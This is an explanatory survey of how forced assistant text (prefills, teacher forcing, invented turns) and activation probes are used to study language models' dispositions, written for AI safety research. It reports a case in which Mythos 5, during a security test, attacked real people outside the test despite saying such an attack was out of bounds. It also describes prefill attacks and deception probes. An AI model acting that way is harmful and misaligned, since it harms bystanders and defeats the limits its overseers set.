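# What forced assistant text reveals and hides about a language model's own dispositions

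## Forced text, activations and what counts as a disposition

Forced text is text that a researcher writes into a chat model's side of a conversation in place of the model's own words. The researcher may let the model continue from that text or record the numbers the model computes while processing it. Both practices are common in AI safety research. Testers use forced text to see whether a model will continue misconduct that somebody else began, and interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, use it to build detectors for things like deception. Researchers usually want to use these replies, which the model did not write, to learn how it behaves when it writes its own.

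### How a chat model writes a reply

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each time, the input is all the text so far, regardless of who wrote it.

To turn this into a conversation, developers wrap the text in a template, with markers that show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. The model's reply is whatever it writes after the assistant marker. A researcher with access to the template can type something there first. In documentation for an early version of its interface, Anthropic gave an example in which the caller put "Hello, my name is" after the assistant marker and the model continued with "Claude". The markers differ between model families, but supplied words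 can always go directly after the one that opens the assistant's turn, as Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Prefilling Attack*.

In an example from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a user asks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to choose between indie games and blockbuster games, and the model answers "Indie games." The researchers then replace that answer with one they wrote in favour of blockbuster games. "Indie games" is on-policy text because the model itself produced it in that context. Text from any other source, whether a person, another model or the same model in a different conversation, is off-policy, so the blockbuster answer is off-policy.

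How far off-policy a word is can be put in numbers. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the model gives "indie" a probability of 0.98 as its first word and "blockbuster" 0.02. The surprise of a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats, so "indie" carries 0.02 nats of surprise and "blockbuster" 3.9. Entropy is the surprise to expect on average before the token arrives. Here it is about 0.1 nats, which is low, because nearly all the probability sits on one word. KL divergence compares two whole distributions $P$ and $Q$, for instance one model's next-token predictions before and after safety training:

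$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as $P$ puts probability on tokens to which $Q$ gives little.

### Three forms of forcing

In teacher forcing, the researcher supplies the whole reply, here the full case for blockbuster games, and the model generates none of it. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the supplied words so far, even where it would have picked different ones. The researcher gets a prediction and a set of activations for each token.

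A prefill supplies only the opening. Wang and colleagues inserted roughly the first 25 words of an answer, stopping mid-sentence so that the model had to continue. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5's reply praises blockbuster games for a paragraph, then switches to favoring indie games. A prefill can also go into the reasoning that many models write before their visible answer.

The third form is an invented earlier turn, a complete reply that the model didn't write. Wang and colleagues wrote a past answer in which the assistant chose blockbuster games, added a short user message asking for one final answer, and let the model write its entire next reply.

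### Activations and probes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers for that token, called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers, and its activations are vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer updates a token's activation using information from that token and earlier ones, never later ones. Researchers therefore distinguish prompt-side states, the activations at tokens before the reply begins, from response-side states, the activations at tokens in the reply. Forcing a reply changes the response-side states, which depend on the reply's text, but not the prompt-side states, which the model computes before the reply begins.

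A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for deception, a researcher runs the model over replies labelled deceptive or honest, stores the activation $h$ for each, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for the deceptive replies and low for the honest ones. This probe is linear because its score is based on a weighted sum of the activation's values.

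The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If a probe gives two deceptive replies scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest replies 0.7 and 0.2, the deceptive reply scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC describes performance only on the texts used to measure it, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 on forced replies may do much worse on replies the model writes itself.

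Researchers often try to infer something about a model by applying a probe to its activations on a reply it did not give, which is called counterfactual probing. In the games example, they would feed the blockbuster answer to a model that prefers indie games and look in its activations for a trace of that preference, which the text contradicts.

### Why researchers force text

Some behaviours are so rare that waiting for natural examples is impractical. If a model does something once in 10,000 conversations, collecting 100 examples takes about a million conversations. A person with another model's help can write 100 examples in an afternoon.

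Other situations arise only after a long chain of events, so it helps to start the model partway through. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated what had led to this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the automatic summary of the model's earlier work from just before a key step, edited the facts in it, and restarted the model from there many times with simulated tools. This resembles inventing an earlier turn, since the model resumes from an altered account of its own past. It also uses resampling, in which a researcher lets the model continue from a chosen point repeatedly to see the range of what it would do. The team could test which information made a difference by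 changing parts of the summary separately or together.

Forcing also lets a researcher put two different replies under the same question, so any difference in what follows must come from the replies. Wang and colleagues did this by inserting text that argued either for or against the model's usual choice. Natural replies are harder to compare, because when a model answers one question honestly and another deceptively, the questions differ as well as the replies.

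Cappelletti and colleagues used forced text only to control the format of an answer. A quick way to score a multiple-choice test is to check which letter has the highest probability as the model's first token. But many models begin with a phrase such as "I believe", and some begin with "A" as the first word of a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C". The team therefore opened each reply with a short neutral phrase introducing the answer. The average accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B across 13 tests rose by 27 points.

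In one of their results, Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right letter first among all possible tokens on only 2.2% of a set of science questions without the prefill, and on 96.9% with it. Yet it scored 97.1% without any prefill when the researchers compared only the probabilities of the answer letters. So the model could already pick the right answers, and the prefill mostly got it to start with the answer letter. But on a test of moral decision-making, a prefill lowered the older Gemma-7B's score from 77.5% to 64.3%, so even a bland opening can change the answer as well as the format.

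### A disposition is a probability

The purpose of all this work is to learn what a model tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours, and treats them as quantities to estimate from many observed outcomes. It distinguishes propensities from capabilities, of which more is always better, because a model can fail a task through too much caution as well as too little. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the share of test scenarios in a given context that end in a misaligned action, and scores models separately under no pressure and under maximum pressure.

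A disposition can have a similar definition: it is the probability that a model does something, in a given context, when it writes its own reply. If $c$ is the context and $B$ is the set of all replies that count as the behaviour, then

$$P(B \mid c) = \sum_{y \in B} P(y \mid c)$$

where $P(y \mid c)$ is the probability of the exact reply $y$, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Nobody can add up every possible reply, so in practice researchers sample some and count. Before inserting anything, Wang and colleagues put each of their questions to the model in seven different wordings, and kept only those on which it made the same choice every time. That gave them a baseline from the model's own conduct.

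The context in the definition matters a great deal. *EigenBench* (2025) compared five models, each under five different instructions about what character to adopt, using scores that reflect how language models judge one another's answers. The instructions accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the choice of model for 21%, so some tendencies seem to persist across prompts, but the prompt mattered more in this test. Järviniemi and colleagues found a starker case, in which Mythos 5's answers to a direct question were a poor guide to its behavior during a task. When their edited summary contained 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person outside the test, the model usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of bounds and harm someone real. When it resumed its task from the same summary, it continued the attack in every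 sample.

Prefilling changes the context too, and elementary probability shows what follows. Let $a$ be some opening of a reply. Then

$$P(B \mid c) = P(a \mid c)\,P(B \mid c, a) + P(\text{not } a \mid c)\,P(B \mid c, \text{not } a)$$

A prefill experiment measures $P(B \mid c, a)$, how often the behaviour follows once the opening is in place, but not $P(a \mid c)$, how often the model would write that opening by itself. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 90% of the time after an agreeable opening, but writes such an opening only once in 100,000 replies. That route adds 9 in a million to its disposition to give harmful answers. The 90% is a fact about the model, and an important one if outsiders can insert the opening, but it is not the rate at which the model misbehaves unaided.

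Teacher forcing supplies part of what is missing, since multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the supplied reply gives $P(y \mid c)$ exactly. But this is the probability of only one wording out of a vast number. A reply of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 1 in 70,000, even when it is typical of what the model writes.

No equation of this kind exists for activations. A high probe score on a forced lie may reflect something that is also present when the model lies unprompted, or only that the text is false. So for every method built on forcing, only a comparison with the model's own replies can show whether the state a researcher has imposed is evidence about $P(B \mid c)$.

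### Who can still force text

For some time, prefilling was an ordinary feature for paying customers. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for getting structured data, skipping introductions and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Anthropic withdrew it from newer models on 5 February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, according to the company's *Release notes*. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that a request ending in a partial assistant message returns an error on the Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview and later models. It explains that models now follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary.

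Anthropic is retiring the older models that still accept prefills. Its *Model deprecations* lists Sonnet 4.5 as retired on 30 November 2026 and Opus 4.5, the model in the games example, as due to retire on 22 January 2027. Haiku 4.5 would then be the only Claude model that accepts prefills on the platforms that Anthropic runs.

Researchers can still invent earlier turns in a conversation, but on some models Anthropic now limits when they can send back the model's past reasoning as well. *Preserved thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that the interface returns an error if a customer sends back that reasoning after changing anything that came before it. The rule applies on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to recently opened accounts on several other models. Anthropic wants to stop competitors from extracting the reasoning to train their own models. Researchers can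 still edit the history if they leave out the reasoning attached to it, and the page says they can also add a turn from another company's model to the end of a conversation as plain text.

Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted prefills through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Eight of these had enough stable preferences to study. Reading activations is harder than prefilling because it requires the model's weights, which the leading American companies do not release for their best models. Apart from work by the companies and by testers with special access, much of the evidence on forced text therefore comes from open-weight models or older versions of closed ones.

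## What forcing a response changes inside the model and what it leaves the same

A standard transformer, the design behind most chat models, computes the same activations for a given sequence of tokens whether the model wrote them or a researcher did. Forcing a reply therefore changes which tokens the model processes but not how it processes them.

### How a token becomes an activation

In the games example, suppose the model has just opened its reply with "indie". It then processes the new token:

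1. It looks up a fixed vector for that token.
2. In each layer, it multiplies the token's current vector by fixed matrices to get three other vectors, called a query, a key and a value.
3. It compares the query with the keys of this token and all earlier ones, averages their values, giving more weight to closer matches, and adds the result to the token's vector.
4. A small network then processes this vector alone and adds its own output. The sum is the token's activation at that layer, and the next layer starts from it.
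5. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into probabilities for the next token.

None of these steps has an input for where the token came from. If a researcher types "indie" after the assistant marker, the model looks up the same vector and everything after that is the same too. The activation at layer $\ell$ for the $t$-th token of a reply is a fixed function of the context $c$ and the reply so far:

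$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell(c, y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

This also holds for unlikely words. With the invented figures used earlier, the model would open about one reply in 50 with "blockbuster" on its own, and its activations at that word would be the same as if somebody had forced it.

Programs store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The model computes every key and value from activations, using fixed weights, so it can rebuild the cache from the tokens. The cache is therefore not a private memory of having written the text. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six small models write 30 tokens with the cache, then 30 tokens while recomputing everything at each step. Each model produced the same tokens both ways.

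### Recording a reply after the model has written it

Researchers rely on this equivalence even when they study a model's own replies. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, followed a common procedure. Two Llama models first wrote replies of up to 512 tokens. Anderson then ran each model over the prompt and its finished reply together, which is teacher forcing with the model's own words, and saved the last layer's activations at the last prompt token and every reply token. This gives $T+1$ activations for a reply of $T$ tokens. The last prompt token is included because the model predicts the first token of its reply from the activation there.

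The second pass is quicker because all the tokens are already known, so the model can process them in parallel. During writing, each step has to wait for the previous token. According to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, the two modes perform the same mathematical operations, but the parallel one often handles three to five times as many tokens per second. (Engineers call the parallel mode "prefill", which can cause confusion with the supplied opening of a reply.)

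Karvonen and colleagues study how a customer can check that a company ran the model it promised. Some existing methods compare compressed records of the model's activations with the customer's own recomputation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest company could make up any text, run the right model over it and pass this check perfectly. So matching activations show only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it.

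A model may be able to detect inserted text, because the activations at a token depend on everything before it, including the states from which the model made its earlier predictions. They can therefore carry information that a word was unlikely or out of character. They would carry the same information if the model had drawn that word by chance. So if the context and the computation are the same, any difference researchers measure between a model's own text and inserted text, such as in entropy, must come from the words themselves.

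Forced words can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, ran Llama-3-8B over the reference answers to factual questions. The model's own answer disagreed with the reference on about two thirds of the questions. On these, it never ranked every token of the reference answer first, but it ranked 37.6% of the individual tokens first when given the tokens before them. The researchers attribute this to part of an answer making the rest predictable. After "Massachusetts", for example, a model may well predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. The model makes that prediction itself, but only from a state it would not have reached without the forced text.

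### Why the prompt-side states cannot change

Forcing a response doesn't change the model's states at the prompt tokens, because step 3 draws only on the current token and earlier ones. Kwon (2026) points out in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* that the state at the last prompt token is bit-for-bit identical with and without a prefill, so any measure of the request's harmfulness taken from that state must also be the same.

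A researcher who finds that a prompt-side reading "survives" a prefill has confirmed how transformers work but learned nothing new about the model. The advantage of prompt-side readings is that they are always readings of the state from which the model would have begun its own reply, even if the researcher then forces a different one.

Only tokens that come before the forced text are sure to keep the same activations. Wang and colleagues put a short user message after their invented answer. That message is part of the prompt for the model's next reply, but its activations can depend on the invented answer.

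### When a replay differs from the original

The equivalence requires the same tokens, the same computation and exact arithmetic. In practice, each of these can fail.

Suppose a model writes 500 tokens of reasoning and then a ten-token answer, and a researcher replays only the prompt and the answer. Without the reasoning to draw on, the model's activations on the answer tokens will differ, and an answer that was nearly certain may become very unlikely. The answer is off-policy in this shortened context, even though the model wrote every word of it.

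Template differences cause the same problem on a smaller scale. A missing turn marker, an extra blank line or a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the top of a conversation) changes the context for everything that follows. The tokens can also differ even when the text is identical. If a researcher saves a reply as plain text, the software may later split it into different tokens than the model wrote. Saving the token IDs avoids this.

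Activation steering changes a model's computation by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, to push it towards some concept or mood. The activations, and the keys and values in the cache, then depend on the added vector as well as the tokens, so re-running the same text without steering gives a different cache.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether that difference affects behaviour. They built a steering vector from passages describing pleasant and unpleasant states. A model then "visited" two meaningless places, such as Zone W6 and Zone H0, six times each and wrote a few sentences per visit. Berg and Kaiser steered the model during visits to only one of the zones. They then turned steering off, asked the model which zone it would continue in, and measured its preference as the log probability of the steered zone's name minus that of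 the other zone's name.

They compared this preference under the original cache with the preference after recomputing the same transcript without steering. The words alone had an effect. More positive steering produced more positive descriptions, and the model leaned towards the zone it had described more favourably. But in the main model, OLMo-2-32B, the preference generally rose more steeply under the original cache than under the recomputed one, even though the text was identical.

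In a second experiment, the models wrote all the descriptions without steering, and the researchers applied steering only while re-running the finished text to build a new cache. This is a cleaner test because steering could not have influenced the wording. The effect appeared in five of seven open-weight models. In one session, OLMo-2-32B preferred the steered zone by 3.53 nats (odds of about 34 to 1) with the steered cache and by 1.78 nats (about 6 to 1) without it. Random vectors of the same size had much smaller effects.

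These results fit the account above, because steering changes the function $F$ itself. If a researcher using the two-pass procedure steers a model while it writes, then records its activations in a second pass without steering, the recording will miss part of what influenced the model's later choices.

In some unusual designs, an ordinary re-run of the tokens doesn't reproduce the original cache, even without steering. The model in *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), for example, processes each token it generates together with the internal state from the token before, and the text doesn't contain those states. Three passes over the text brought the reconstructed keys and values to within about 1.2% of the originals.

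Computers round numbers during calculations, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. The software that generates text and the software that re-runs it often add numbers in different orders or store them at different precision. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared generation with and without a cache in three models. At 16-bit precision, the two methods produced different text. At 32-bit precision, they chose the same tokens in all 600 examples for each model, and the KL divergence between their predictions was below $3 \times 10^{-8}$ nats. This points to rounding as the cause. But the six models that Qasim and colleagues tested produced the same text at 16-bit precision, so rounding doesn't always change the words, at least over 30 tokens.

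Running the same model in two different programs makes a tiny difference on average, but the difference can be far larger for individual tokens. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports a difference of 0.0008 nats per token between a standard generation program and the training program that re-ran its text. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also found small average differences between two programs, but a gap of up to 1.0 for a few extreme tokens.

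Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that two programs can run the same input through different sub-networks, which makes their outputs differ more. One remedy, from *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), is to record which sub-networks the model used during generation and reuse them in the second pass.

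Rounding matters little in most work on forced text. Still, it is sensible to run the model's own replies and the forced ones through the same second pass, so that researchers don't mistake differences between programs for differences between texts.

### Three averages that are easy to confuse

If forcing leaves the computation alone, what can go wrong when a researcher uses it to study a model's own conduct? The main danger is measuring the right function on the wrong replies. Let $g(y)$ be a probe's score on a reply $y$ to one fixed prompt, and let $B$ again be the set of replies that show some behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request. There are three quantities that a researcher might want or get:

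- the overall average, which is the mean of $g$ over all the replies that the model writes itself
- the average when it complies, which is the mean of $g$ over only those of its own replies that are in $B$
- the forced value, which is $g$ on a reply in $B$ that somebody else wrote.

Suppose a model complies 2% of the time, and the probe reads 0.9 on compliance and 0.1 on refusal. The overall average is

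$$0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1 = 0.116$$

If a model usually refuses, and its replies score 0.1 when it refuses and 0.9 when it complies, a researcher who forces a compliant reply gets 0.9. That score is correct for the forced reply but a poor guide to the model's typical state. The average over all replies is also correct, but no single reply has that score.

This example assumes that the forced value equals the probe's average on the model's own compliant replies, which is usually the assumption that matters. If those replies were instead hesitant and full of warnings, the probe might read 0.6 on them but still read 0.9 on a blunt reply that another model wrote. The forced value would then be 0.3 too high for the model's own compliance, but the average over all its replies would fall only from 0.116 to 0.110. Checking the probe on a random sample of the model's replies would therefore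 hardly reveal the problem, because nearly all of them are refusals.

Researchers can test this directly by collecting compliant replies that the model wrote by itself. If the model complies 2% of the time, collecting 100 such replies takes about 5,000 samples. That is practical for short replies, but the very rare behaviours that lead researchers to force text would take too many samples.

For a prompt-side reading, the three quantities are equal because the score depends only on the prompt. The score therefore can't show which of several possible replies to the same prompt the model will give.

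### Measuring how far off-policy a text is

The probability of a supplied reply, which teacher forcing gives, also measures how far off-policy the reply is. It is easiest to handle as a sum of surprises:

$$-\ln P(y \mid c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln P(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If a 20-token reply has an average surprise of 0.3 nats per token, the model gave each token a probability of about 0.74. The total surprise is 6 nats, so the model would write the reply word for word with probability $e^{-6}$, or about once in 400 tries. At 3 nats per token, each token has a probability of about 0.05 and the total is 60 nats. The probability of the whole reply is then about $10^{-26}$, too low for it to appear in any practical amount of sampling.

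Rounding is negligible on this scale. At 0.0008 nats per token, it adds up to 0.016 nats over 20 tokens.

Total surprisal also depends on length, since 200 typical tokens at 0.3 nats each add up to 60 nats. The total is therefore informative only when compared with the model's own replies of similar length to the same prompt. If those average 0.3 nats per token, a supplied text that averages 3 is far off-policy. A low average is weaker evidence that a text is on-policy, because a reply can have one very unlikely word where it turns from refusal to compliance, followed by enough predictable words to make the average look ordinary.

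These probabilities also suggest a way to correct for forcing. If another model wrote the replies, and gave reply $y$ a probability of $Q(y \mid c)$, a researcher could weight each one by

$$w(y) = \frac{P(y \mid c)}{Q(y \mid c)}$$

Importance sampling would weight each reply by how much more or less likely the studied model $P$ is to write it than the other model $Q$. With enough samples from $Q$, the weighted average of $g$ approaches the studied model's own average, provided that $Q$ can produce every reply that $P$ can. Restricting the weighted average to replies in $B$ would give the studied model's average when it complies.

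The method works when the two distributions are close. If both models assign the 20-token reply a surprisal of 0.3 nats per token, its weight is 1. Developers use such weights in training to correct for small differences between the program that generates text and the one that learns from it. *FP8-RL* (2026) notes that in practice, even with these small differences, people clip extreme weights or leave out unreliable tokens or sequences to keep the results stable.

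The method fails for the reply at 3 nats per token. If its author gave it 0.3 nats per token, the weight is $e^{-54}$, or about $10^{-24}$. Rescaling the weights of a set of such replies to add up to 1 doesn't fix this, because small differences in surprise become huge differences in weight, and one or two replies determine the whole average. For example, if the author finds two 20-token replies equally likely, one at 2.9 nats per token counts 55 times as much as one at 3.1.

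The replies that the studied model would really write, perhaps hesitant ones with warnings, may also be missing from the set, and weighting can't make up for that. When a person wrote the text, the researcher has no $Q$ to divide by and so can't compute the weights.

This is less of a problem with a short prefill, because the model writes the rest of the response itself. A five-token opening with a surprisal of 3 nats per token has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. The researcher can report this probability beside the result, although the model may be much more likely to open with some similar phrase.

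## Exposure bias: how models behave on histories they would not have written

Language models also learn to write through teacher forcing. A developer runs the model over text that people wrote and adjusts its weights to make each actual next token more probable. In this stage of training, the model predicts from other people's words, but when it later writes by itself, it predicts from its own, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. They worried that after one odd word, the model would be predicting from unfamiliar text and so would be more likely to write another.

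An experimenter who forces a reply creates a similar mismatch, since the model then has to continue from a history it wouldn't have written. Research on exposure bias therefore helps predict how a model will behave after a forced reply.

### How fast errors could compound

Robotics researchers encountered the same problem. Suppose a program learns to steer a car in a racing game by copying recordings of a skilled driver. The driver rarely leaves the middle of the track, so the recordings rarely show how to get back from the edge. One small mistake can take the program to a position that was not in its training data, where it is likely to make another mistake.

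Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let $T$ be the number of steps, and let $\epsilon$ be the program's average chance of a mistake per step in the situations that the expert encountered. The chance that it goes wrong at some point is at most $T\epsilon$. In the worst case, the first mistake spoils everything after it, which costs at most $T$ steps. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

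$$T \times T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$$

The remedy is to correct the learner in the situations it gets itself into. In the algorithm Ross and colleagues proposed, the program drives, an expert supplies the right action for each position the program reaches, and the program trains on those positions too. If its error rate in its own situations is $\epsilon$, then over $T$ steps it disagrees with the expert only $T\epsilon$ times on average.

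With an error rate of 0.01 over 20 steps, the first formula gives 4 mistakes and the second gives 0.2. This comparison slightly favors the second method, because a 1% error rate may be harder to reach in the program's own situations than in the expert's. It also counts only wrong actions. If a single wrong action, such as driving off a cliff, can do damage that even an expert couldn't repair, the total harm under the second method can still grow with the square of the number of steps.

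The figure of 4 is an upper bound, and a real system may make far fewer mistakes. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem where mistakes grow with $T^2$ when $\epsilon$ is small, but even there the formula gives only about 1.9 mistakes for these numbers. In that problem, one slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip cancels it. A mistake in ordinary prose does less damage to what follows, since a reader who meets a misspelled word can usually still guess the next one. How close language models come to the upper bound depends on how well they recover from mistakes, which has to be measured.

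### The dispute over its size

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, trained a language model on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. They then had it continue real Wikipedia passages and passages it had written itself. They divided the score of the continuations of real passages by the score of the continuations of the model's own passages. If exposure bias were serious, this ratio would be well above 1 and would rise as the passages got longer.

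It did neither. For passages of 20 to 60 words, the ratios on five measures of quality and diversity all lay between 0.998 and 1.008. When the researchers shuffled the words of the real passages, the ratio on one quality measure rose from 1.06 for the shortest passages to 1.10 for the longest. Badly damaged histories therefore made the model's text worse, and longer ones more so, but the model still wrote fairly good text afterwards, which He et al. call self-recovery.

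Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They treated another copy of GPT-2, with extra training on Wikipedia, as an approximate ideal writer. At each token, they used KL divergence to measure how far GPT-2's prediction was from the ideal writer's, first on human-written histories, to get a baseline error per token, and then on histories that GPT-2 had written. If errors didn't compound, the total error on GPT-2's own text would be the baseline times the length. Instead, it grew nearly in proportion to the square of the length, over texts of up to 512 tokens. The total error was 61% above the no-compounding figure when GPT-2 always chose the most probable token, and 39% above it when GPT-2 sampled at random from its full distribution.

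Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. The main test by He and colleagues scored continuations on their own, without checking whether they fit the preceding text. It also used short histories and random sampling. Arora and colleagues followed the text for much longer, and their largest effects came with generation methods that tend to make a model repeat itself. But He and colleagues also tested next-word predictions, using an existing model in place of the source of real text, and got ratios of only about 1.02.

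The ideal writer is a weak point in the later study because it too had learned from human text, so its predictions midway through a strange GPT-2 passage may be a poor guide to good writing. The safest conclusion is that the damage is small over a few dozen sampled words but can build up over hundreds, especially if the model gets stuck in a loop.

We can't infer much from either result about the size of the problem in current chat models, because developers now also use reinforcement learning. In this training, a model writes its own attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones. Like the racing program, it practices in situations it got itself into, and it can still earn the reward if it recovers from a mistake.

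### Errors in a model's own record

The question arose in a new form when models began to work through tasks with many steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total and report the new total. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best open-weight model in this test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

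The growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in it could explain this. To separate the two, the researchers wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They marked a turn correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

When the history contained no errors, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As errors were added, their accuracy fell steadily, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long conversations better, but their size didn't protect them from self-conditioning.

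Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reason before each answer, were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had made these models aim for success at the task instead of a likely continuation, or that starting each turn with fresh reasoning weakened the influence of earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't stop earlier errors from making them less accurate, and asking models to check their earlier work gave mixed results. Deleting older turns from the conversation helped.

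A calculation with invented figures shows why a good predictor might behave like this. Suppose 99% of the ledgers in its training text come from careful bookkeepers, who get 1% of entries wrong, and the rest come from careless ones, who get 30% wrong. For a new ledger, the chance that the first entry is wrong is about 1.3%. If three of the first ten entries are wrong, the odds are about 24 to 1 that the bookkeeper is careless, and the chance that the next entry is wrong rises to about 29%.

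Both percentages are correct predictions, but for different contexts. If the model wrote ledgers by itself, it would make exactly three errors in the first ten entries about 3 times in 1,000. A researcher who forces that record and then reports an error rate of 29% has measured the model's behaviour in a situation it would rarely reach. Sinha and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that models do this calculation, but they offer a similar explanation: models learn from examples in the prompt, including their own past errors.

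### Wrong values and false reports

A forced error can also spread without making the model more careless. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested Qwen3-8B without reasoning on a ledger task in which it had to number each record. It never lost count in 20 runs of 400 steps. In a follow-up, Serval raised one number in the model's past answers by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still exactly ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. It added one correctly each time, but a tester who only compared its answers with the true count would have marked them all wrong.

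When a short reminder of the true count came before each message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run. But in another test, a block of irrelevant text before each record made the model lose count at some point in all 20 runs, even though nobody had altered its answers. Researchers who insert an error therefore need a comparison in which they insert text without an error.

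*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison for agents, which are models that act through software tools. An agent's history partly describes the world outside the conversation, and an edit can make that description false. The team paused 319 tasks just after an agent had saved a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over from edited versions of the history. They measured how many of the next few values were correct at the end.

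With a harmless note at the end of the history, the models got 51% of these values right. A truthful note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%. In another version, the researchers rewrote the agent's own past action so that it appeared to have saved the correct value, while the wrong one was still in the system. This lowered the score from 50% with the unedited history to 44%, even though the edited history showed the correct value.

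The agent may have seen the step as finished and not gone back to it, but that doesn't explain why more of the loss came from other steps than from the edited one. The two edits also differed in more than whether they were true, since the note came in a user's message and the rewritten action appeared to be the agent's own.

In a second experiment, the team stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, either kept or undid the change, and then showed the next model a message reporting success or failure. The report of success cut the share of tasks completed from 45% to 28% when the change had been undone, but raised it from 38% to 49% when the change had been kept. The report of failure also stated that no data had changed, so the two messages differed in content as well as truth. The effect of the report clearly depended on the state of the database in six of the eight models tested,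 which came from four companies.

These newer models were using the history sensibly, as information about what remained to be done. When the history was false, they did worse for reasons that had little to do with their ability or willingness to do the task.

### The same error in the user's turn

If a model continues from a false statement in its own reply, it may lack the knowledge to see the error, or it may see the error and fail to act on it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to tell these apart by putting the same error in two places. In one condition the error was in the assistant's reply, which the model then continued. In the other it was in the user's message, and the model wrote a new reply. The blind spot is the share of the model's success in the second condition that disappears in the first:

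$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in assistant's turn})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in user's turn})}$$

Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. On one set of school math problems, Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 97%. A related model trained on long reasoning traces got the right answer 69% of the time when the error was the user's and 60% when it was the assistant's, a blind spot of 13%.

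Training data seems to explain much of this. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several datasets and found that the typical example in ordinary instruction data had none, while the typical example had 30 in one collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 5,300 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no training, cut the average blind spot by 89%, so the models could often correct the error but rarely began to do so on their own.

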